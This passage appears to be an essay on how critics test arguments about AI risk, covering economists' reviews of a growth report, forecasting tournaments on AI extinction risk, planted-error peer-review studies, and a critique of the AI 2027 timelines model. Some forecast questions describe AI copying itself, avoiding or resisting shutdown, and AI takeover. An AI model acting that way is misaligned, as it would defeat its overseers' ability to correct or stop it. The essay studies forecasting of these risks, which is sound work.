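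Davidson's case relies on endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from ideas that people produce. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, so growth accelerated. This loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI systems that could do people's work might restore it, because the economy could use its extra output to build more of them.

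Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists several growth economists in the report's acknowledgements, including Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Chad Jones. Benjamin Jones called the report balanced and thought-provoking, said it acknowledged debates and uncertainties, and then discussed his comments with Davidson.

Another reviewer, who spent about seven hours on the report and some background reading, found Davidson's assessment reasonable and accepted that AI might cause explosive growth for a time, but doubted that the growth would last. The reviewer had understood Davidson's main claim, and the objection does not contradict it, because his definition sets no minimum duration. Duration still matters a great deal for the consequences. Two years of 30% growth would make the economy 1.7 times as large, and twenty years would make it 190 times as large.

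Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, praised the report for making him think explicitly about the subject, then raised concerns. The first, headed "Transformative AI and Anthropocentric GWP", was about the report's framing. GWP is gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and "anthropocentric" means centred on humans. A measure designed for an economy of human buyers may be a poor guide to one in which AI systems produce largely for each other. This objection is to how Davidson posed the question, and is similar in that way to Garfinkel's doubt that AI systems would be single units.

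None of these objections misstates Davidson's claims. Davidson also wrote that he had changed the report substantially since Korinek's review, often because of such feedback. A misread author might clarify his wording but would have little reason to change his argument.

The economists were outsiders to AI safety, but Davidson had written his argument largely in the language of their own field, so they could test whether a model of growth supported his conclusion without knowing any of the terms in Field's survey. They had also agreed to spend hours on the question, and economists who thought it absurd would probably have declined. Davidson's argument also depends on whether anyone can build AI that replaces human workers, which was outside the economists' expertise.

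## Forecasters and opposing teams as critics

Growth economists could test Davidson's report because he had written it in the terms of their field. No single field covers every premise of an argument like Carlsmith's, so an author may look for people who are good at prediction in general, or ask people who disagree to examine each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried both on AI risk. The group includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters. The institute has also begun to compare its participants' answers with actual events.

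### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and general researchers on existential risk. The recruitment notice, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told them they would compete on accuracy and on how persuasive their reasons were. After an initial round of forecasts, they spent nearly three months discussing their answers in teams, and towards the end they wrote summaries for other teams.

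The two groups differed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported "minimal convergence" during the tournament.

This could mean that each side had heard the other's best arguments and rejected them, but some participants remember little arguing. In the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one wrote that nobody on their team, themselves included, got a discussion going in the first discussion round, and that they then dropped out. Another said that only about a third of the group took part, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided it. A biology expert with little to contribute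 on AI went along with everyone else's predictions. Laird, another participant, doubted that people could make such complex arguments in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls.

People with complaints about a tournament have more reason to write about it than satisfied people do. However, one expert reported persuading quite a few participants to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions.

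Peter McCluskey, who had signed up as a superforecaster, gave a fuller account in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023). He thought the discussion had produced most of its value within a couple of weeks. The organisers had spread it over 59 questions, and he would have preferred a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he interacted with only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

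McCluskey also noticed how outnumbered the AI experts were. The question on AI extinction drew answers from 88 superforecasters, 27 experts on the subject and 44 other experts, and he suspected that this put mild pressure on the AI experts to conform. (The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives a total of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which must be the wrong way round if his count is right.)

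McCluskey's best example is the question of how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost. The AI experts' prediction fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the discussions. McCluskey expected $12 billion by 2030, and in 2023 he had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for one company's next model. If he is right, other people talked the experts out of the better answer.

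The scoring may have added to the pressure. The institute could score forecasts for 2030 against what happened, but nobody will be able to do that for forecasts of extinction by 2100. For long-run questions, it rewarded forecasts close to the median of other participants, excluding anyone the forecaster had talked to. Someone who believed the risk was 10% but expected the others to say 1% would have scored better by writing 1%. McCluskey thought this encouraged groupthink, although the rewards may have been too small to matter.

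For these reasons, the tournament is weak evidence that competent generalists reject the case for AI risk once they understand it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. A sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with critics such as Quintin Pope.

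### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to test these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study in detail.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament, where all eleven had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The organisers expected the eleven members of the concerned group to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first candidates for this group, and the organisers then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and the effective altruism community.

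The study recruited people who disagreed, which suited its purpose but limits what readers can infer from the result about superforecasters in general. These sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one persuasion tournament, so an author who failed to convince them would have learned less than one who failed to convince eleven superforecasters picked at random.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent reading list for the concerned group. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for questions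 that might change their minds.

The table shows each group's estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they became more worried as a group. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

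Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six credited the way governments and the public were starting to respond to AI, just after OpenAI had released its model GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and a fifth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The sixth gave no reason. So at most three of these changes could have come from the sceptics' arguments.

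The study could move from catastrophe to takeover because it defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith does. It required either human extinction or a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Under Carlsmith's sixth premise, permanent AI rule over eight billion living people would almost certainly be a catastrophe, but it would not meet the study's definition. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI, and found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading.

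The narrow definition does not explain the gap, though. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

### Understanding without agreement

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers and found that each side could describe the other's case well. The sceptics wrote that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should not outweigh the lack of real examples, and the concerned group attributed all of these arguments to them. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported the concerned group's beliefs that AI is advancing fast, that aligning it is hard, and that competition makes companies careless.

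Each group's summary of the other's case left out at least one argument. The sceptics omitted the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right, which is Soares's reply to Carlsmith. The concerned group omitted the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough. Participants named only three arguments for each side, so an omitted argument may have come fourth.

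The researchers judged these summaries themselves rather than asking participants whether the other side had understood them, so the survey did not strictly test comprehension. Some participants did complain, though, that their opponents misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Even so, misreading is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the concerned group's median at the end was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

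Researchers in other fields also seldom abandon their theories after working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of participating scholars said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One of the last group explained that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. The participants in the AI project had no such study to run, so they could only try to agree on future events that would show who was right.

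### The search for a question that would settle it

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might happen by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and careful ones on four others, one of which ran to 2070. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

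Rosenberg and colleagues used the same rule that required Carlsmith to lower his estimate slightly after the superforecasters' reviews. A forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, she must lower her estimate to about 15.7%.

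The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who now says 0.1% cannot believe there is more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The table gives median answers for five of the events. METR tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The event in the first row is that METR or a similar group finds that AI can do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Each cell is a separate median, so the rows do not average exactly.

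| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds dangerous capabilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change theirs | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
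| Major powers declare war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The METR question did most to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. For the middle pair, one sceptic and one concerned participant, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but only to 1%.

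US growth above 4% by 2030 would not have changed either side's median estimate of the risk. Much faster growth mattered more, at least to the concerned group, whose most informative question was whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The group's median estimate was 26% if that happened and about 20% if it didn't. Many of the 2030 questions about what AI would be able to do were not very informative for either side.

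The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the concerned group's was whether respected alignment researchers would. So each side would take most notice of its own experts. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people expect a trusted colleague's change of mind to signal new evidence than because they simply conform. Relying on colleagues this way is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group will be slow to react to evidence that is already public.

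The two sides might disagree about what an event meant even after it happened. If someone reported that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried participant would be more likely to imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic would be more likely to imagine a harmless case that met the wording of the question. A better-written question could reduce that difference, and the organisers invited readers to find stronger questions.

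### Trust in long chains of reasoning

The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The organisers also asked about the next thousand years and added other bad outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The median probability of at least one bad outcome from AI was then 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. However, the sceptics expected humans to stop being the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned expected this in 2045.

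These figures come from 22 people the organisers chose for the study. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the 30% beside the 3% and 0.38% from the 2022 tournament as if they all came from the same people. Forecasts of the year in which AI displaces humans are also hard to interpret, because people who expect to hand decisions willingly to trustworthy machines could give an early date without being worried.

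Part of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as a good reason. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use in forecasting. The sceptics also tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, especially humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

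There is some reason to distrust long arguments. One of the concerned participants, summarising the other side, wrote that arguments built from several steps and vague concepts, with no direct evidence, are often wrong. But a critic who discounts all such arguments will give a low number to sound and unsound ones alike, so that number is little help in judging a particular argument. A critic who is easily persuaded by theory has the opposite fault. An author would need to know how both critics had judged similar arguments in fields where the answer is now known. The Forecasting Research Institute lists two open questions: whether trust in theoretical arguments goes with accuracy, and whether the same split would appear in other debates.

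Asking forecasters for a probability on every step of an argument helps show where they disagree with it. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave high probabilities to his early premises and lower ones to the last three, so he could see where they disagreed. A general remark that six-step arguments seldom work would not have shown him which of his six steps they doubted.

### How the forecasts have fared

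In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of AI ability.

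| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was ten years too late (2035), and the experts' was five years too late (2030).

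The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1 if they are counted as a single surprise, which is modest evidence. Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. They are not, since one unexpectedly fast advance in language models could have produced all four.

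The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected all new technology to arrive sooner, and this happened to be more accurate for AI than for hydrogen. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

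Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, as expected when errors are partly independent. Taking the median could not have corrected the AI forecasts, because both groups made the same mistake.

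### What a short-run record says about the long run

In one large project that compared superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock has found that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, but are much less accurate at that range than over two years or less. Nobody has measured the accuracy of forecasts that extend to 2100.

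The tournament made it possible to test whether short-run accuracy was related to long-run estimates, because the same people answered both kinds of question. If the best short-run forecasters had mostly given low estimates of AI risk, that would have been a reason to lean towards low estimates. But the institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

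This result is weaker than it sounds, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and most participants were already skilled, which makes any correlation with skill harder to detect. But it does remove the simplest reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, which is that superforecasters have the better record. In this tournament, their record was no better than the experts', and it was worse on AI.

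The experts' better record on AI does not show that they are better at forecasting extinction either. Both sides in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. They also said in advance that some striking kinds of progress would hardly change their estimates. If AI systems were writing published review articles and popular apps by themselves before 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the median concerned participant's would stay at 21%.

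But people can be wrong about how they will react. Carlsmith's numbers implied that he would be fairly calm when advanced AI arrived, and he realised on reflection that he would not be. A sceptic who gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold by 2025 may also have misjudged how it would change their other beliefs. The institute could ask the same people the extinction question again to see whether their estimates have moved as little as they predicted.

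More of the questions resolve in 2030. One from 2022 asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists; the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Most of the 2023 questions also resolve in 2030, and the two sides disagree widely on several of them. For example, the concerned group gave an 80% chance that governments would require tests of AI models before release, while the sceptics gave 10%. One group will turn out to have understood the 2020s better, but the institute leaves open how much more we should then trust that group's estimate for 2100.

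## How many hours the critic spends, and the case of AI 2027

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on AI risk. Most critics spend far less on an AI strategy argument. One of the economists who reviewed Davidson's report on growth spent about seven hours on it, including background reading. Critics with less time find fewer faults, and also different kinds of faults, because they must learn what an argument says before they can find anything wrong with it, and outsiders have more to learn.

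### A model of reading time

The numbers in this model are invented. A critic who has *h* hours spends the first *f* of them learning the argument. After that, the chance that the critic has found a given error is

1 − exp(−(*h* − *f*)/*c*)

where exp is the exponential function and *c* is the average number of hours of searching that it takes to find the error. The chance is 63% after *c* hours of searching and 86% after twice as many. A critic who stops before *f* hours are up finds nothing.

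Suppose the argument contains a technical slip, such as a badly chosen average, and also a false premise that everyone in the author's community accepts. An insider needs 2 hours to learn the argument, then an average of 10 hours to find the slip and 200 to find the false premise, which never looks suspicious to him. An outsider needs 12 hours to learn the argument, then 30 hours to find the slip but only 15 to find the false premise.

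| Hours spent | Insider finds the slip | Insider finds the false premise | Outsider finds the slip | Outsider finds the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 83% | 9% | 23% | 41% |
| 40 | 98% | 17% | 61% | 85% |
| 80 | over 99% | 32% | 90% | 99% |

After 10 hours the insider has a fair chance of having found the slip, while the outsider is still reading. An author who asks every critic for about a day will therefore get nothing from the outsiders, and may conclude that they have nothing to offer. After about 13 hours the outsider is more likely than the insider to have found the false premise, but the insider always remains more likely to have found the slip.

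How an author divides the hours among critics also matters. Four insiders who spend 10 hours each have a 96% chance together of finding the slip and a 15% chance of finding the false premise, which is nearly as good as one insider who spends 40 hours. Four outsiders who spend 10 hours each find nothing. If an insider spends 10 hours and an outsider 30, the chances are 75% for the slip and 71% for the premise. These figures assume that critics search independently, which favors the four insiders.

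Nobody has measured *f* or *c* for AI strategy arguments. The pattern in the table depends on two assumptions, that outsiders start more slowly and that they are quicker to doubt what insiders take for granted. The second may become less true over time. An outsider who learns an argument from its supporters' writings could come to accept the premise, and would then be as slow as an insider to question it. The model also counts only the real errors a critic finds. An outsider will usually report some misreadings too, which the author needs time to sort out.

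### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical researchers have measured detection rates by deliberately putting errors into papers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), they inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published trials of ways to organise clinical work. They also removed the authors' names and changed the titles. They sent the papers, some months apart, to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and some worked out that the errors were deliberate.

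*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review. On average, these experienced reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. Of the untrained reviewers, 24% did not recommend rejecting the second paper.

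These reviewers worked quickly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) reports that they spent an average of 117 minutes on the third paper if they had taken a short training course and 109 minutes if they had not. If a medical reviewer needs no time to learn how a clinical trial works, finding three errors out of nine in just under two hours corresponds to a *c* of a little under five hours. At that rate a reviewer would need about 11 hours to find 90% of the errors.

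That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the errors were not equally hard to find. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. On every paper, more than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about "the context of study". Extra reviewers also help less when they tend to notice the same flaw.

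Some reviewers also stop early. Schroter and colleagues thought that a few might have stopped searching once they had found enough to condemn a paper. In an earlier experiment, which Godlee, Gale and Martyn published in 1998, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors, according to *The Peer Review Process*. One of those reviewers later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a fuller list. His list included only what he thought worth writing down. A critic who considers an AI strategy argument hopeless may do the same, so an author shouldn't assume that the parts the critic doesn't mention are sound.

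Training reviewers made little difference. On the second paper, reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop or worked through a teaching package found about three major errors, while the others found 2.1. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the two trained groups averaged 3.4 and 3.2 against 2.7, a gap that was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Adding a specialist seems to work better. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials in which a Spanish medical journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers, and found that the final papers improved by 0.58 standard deviations, which puts the average paper reviewed by a statistician above roughly 72% of the others. But the trials covered only 105 papers at one journal, and the score measured how clearly and completely a paper reported its research, not whether the research was right.

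These studies concern errors like the slip in the model. Nobody planted a false premise that the whole medical profession believed, and probably nobody could, since the experiment's designers would believe it too.

### Who read AI 2027 before it came out

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had many more reviewers than Carlsmith's report. According to the scenario, over 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in each of AI governance and AI technical work. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced it, says on its *About Us* page that "hundreds of people" reviewed the text, and thanks about 80 of them by name. They include Carlsmith, Karnofsky, Korinek, Nanda and Sempere, as well as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods.

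The project also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting group, for independent estimates of how soon advanced AI would arrive. FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was 2032, several years later than the other medians. But it got this date by putting its own estimates into the project's model, so it was checking the model's inputs more than its structure.

Neither the scenario nor the project's page reports how long the reviewers spent, and the two figures for the number of reviewers don't match well. Some reviewers saw only parts of the text. Under the model above, if 100 insiders had each spent three hours, at least one would almost certainly have found any given technical error. Yet the timelines supplement, which explains the scenario's forecast of a superhuman coder in 2027, was published with a serious technical error.

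The model assumes that critics search the part of the argument where the error is. *AI 2027* is a story backed by five research supplements and a computer simulation, and a critic with three hours will mostly read the story. A hundred reviewers who never open the simulation won't find a mistake in it. It is also possible that a reviewer noticed the problem and the authors thought it harmless.

Steve Newman, one of the listed reviewers, later publicly disagreed with the supplement on how quickly AI would improve once it could do research. The supplement estimates that humans working alone would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, and that AI would cut this to a year or so. Newman objected that this works only if every part of the research speeds up enormously. If AI could speed up only 95% of the work, the other 5% would still take five years. The *AI 2027* team endorsed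 another researcher's reply that AI systems better than humans at every research task would leave no slow human step, though a shortage of computing power could still matter a great deal. Newman could make his objection without running any code because it concerns a premise of the forecast rather than its arithmetic.

### A sum that never passes 45 months

The timelines supplement relies on METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that a system succeeds at 80% of tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. One of the supplement's two methods starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought this would require a horizon of 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the supplement with him, thought 1.5 months would be enough.

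The horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first. The two forecasters each gave about a 40% chance that this pace would stay constant, apart from any help that AI gives to AI research. They gave about a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

A reader called Peter Johnson was the first to publicly point out something odd about this curve. He changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and reran the simulation. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Johnson complained that the simulation would predict advanced AI within a few years even if the starting ability were negligible.

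A computational physicist who writes as titotal took up Johnson's point and rebuilt the model in his spare time. He published the results on 19 June 2025 as *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The supplement contains almost no equations, so he had to derive them from its description and its code, which is about 300 lines long.

His main finding needs only a geometric series. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

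4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months but never passes it. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into less than four years. If the clock starts in spring 2025, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon at about the start of 2029, and the formula gives imaginary numbers for any later date. The 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon.

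The next table shows how this changes the forecast. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out the supplement's predicted speedup from AI helping with research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
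| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 | 45 |

An AI limited to tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds could not do anything. If the forecast starts from that AI and each doubling of task length takes the same amount of time, the superhuman coder is 17 to 20 years away. If each doubling takes less time than the last, starting there adds between 8 and 15 months to the forecast.

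Titotal did not claim that this alone refutes the curve, since many useful formulas fail outside their intended range. When Johnson raised the problem, the *AI 2027* team gave a similar answer. They admitted that their implementation of the trend was "quick-and-dirty", but reasonably replied that nobody should apply it to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting acceleration wouldn't hold there.

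If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the measured starting horizon, which is the part of the forecast that comes from data, hardly affects the date. If METR's figure were 30 minutes rather than 15, Lifland's threshold would arrive about one month sooner. The 10% matters much more. At 5%, the threshold would arrive after 51 months rather than 37, and at 15% it would arrive after 28. The simulation sampled a range of values for most of its inputs but held the 10% and the starting horizon fixed.

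The supplement gave several reasons for expecting acceleration, but few for that particular figure. One reason was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long ones. Each step takes around six doublings, and 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, so the figure fits the claim. But the claim is a guess about skills that no AI had shown. Titotal suspected the opposite, because an amateur can finish many week-long programming jobs by following tutorials, while a year-long project usually takes someone with experience.

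### What else the rebuilt model showed

One of the supplement's reasons for thinking that progress was accelerating counted against that conclusion. The supplement noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model, about seven months for GPT-4 compared with one month for a more recent system. Titotal redrew the graph using the dates when companies finished the models. This moves the older models back further than the newer ones, so the same progress is spread over a longer period and looks slower. The authors dropped the argument.

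He also found that a graph the team had published on the scenario's website and shared on social media as the forecast's prediction did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest AI systems, which fitted the curve badly. When Lifland compared it with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it was unrepresentative. People had been checking each new AI system against that curve, but they could learn nothing about the model from a good match.

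The supplement's second and preferred method begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The write-up fits a curve to AI systems' scores to estimate when they will match the best humans, but the code instead uses dates that Lifland and Jurkovic chose themselves. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's own range was September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the curve had "informed" these estimates.

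Titotal also made a mistake about the RE-Bench section. He had called it a falsehood, partly because he thought the write-up never mentioned the chosen dates, but they were in a table he had missed despite many hours of work. He corrected his article and apologised for the word "falsehood", though he still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

His most general objection was that the data were compatible with very different futures. He fitted two curves to the 11 points on METR's graph, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicts a horizon of only a few months in that year. He then drew six possible curves, giving a story to justify each but endorsing none. Five of them pass Jurkovic's threshold between 2026 and 2031, and the sixth levels off below it.

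### The authors' answer

Lifland had already checked a draft for factual errors, and he replied below the published critique within five hours. Writing for himself and Kokotajlo, he thanked titotal and conceded three mistakes: the unrepresentative graph, the argument about release dates, and an inconsistency between the RE-Bench dates and the rest of the model. He also agreed that the write-up should have said plainly that the "exponential" curve also speeds up once AI starts helping with research.

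The project awarded titotal $500 under a bounty scheme it had announced with the scenario. The scheme offered $100 for an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario. The award was more than the standard rate of $300 for three errors, but the authors did not say they would have written a different scenario.

Lifland kept the core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". He first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the team's median date, but later added a note that it was plausible that changes made as a result of the critique would do so. Someone who recorded only his first answer would have thought the critique less effective than Lifland later did.

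He defended a modest conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario" rather than the team's median. Lifland estimated that even somebody who was sure that the horizon's growth would not speed up by itself should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%, if they accepted the rest of the model. A single faulty curve cannot refute that claim, and titotal's own six examples are compatible with it. The critique did remove a reason to believe it, so anyone who had been persuaded by the graphs should have become less confident, though people who already trusted the team's judgement had little reason to change their minds.

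The main remaining disagreement was about what to do when there are no data to use. Lifland would rather estimate an important factor by judgement than leave it out, so he defended choosing the RE-Bench dates by hand. Titotal, coming from physics, wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a successful test against existing data before anyone relied on it. Lifland is right that no forecast of 2027 could rest on measurement alone, but a model in which the authors choose most of the influential numbers mainly works out the consequences of their opinions. Lifland accepted part of this in another discussion. He said he had tried not to adjust the numbers to fit what he already believed but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that having so many of them was a reason to distrust the forecast.

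He also called the model the "least bad" one available. A commenter asked whether titotal thought any model met his own standards and, if not, how he expected people to make decisions. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, replied that the critique was meant to show that the published work should not persuade anyone who was not already persuaded, not to offer a rival forecast. A third said that a formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Finding errors in a forecast is a different job from making one, so an author who asks critics for a better model before listening to them will shut out many people who can find errors but could not write a good forecast.

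### The revised model

The project put a revised version of the model on its website on 8 June, 11 days before titotal published his article and after he had written most of it. The revision made Lifland's median for the superhuman coder about two years later with both methods, moving it to 2029 and 2030, so the published critique can't have caused that change. The new version still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027.

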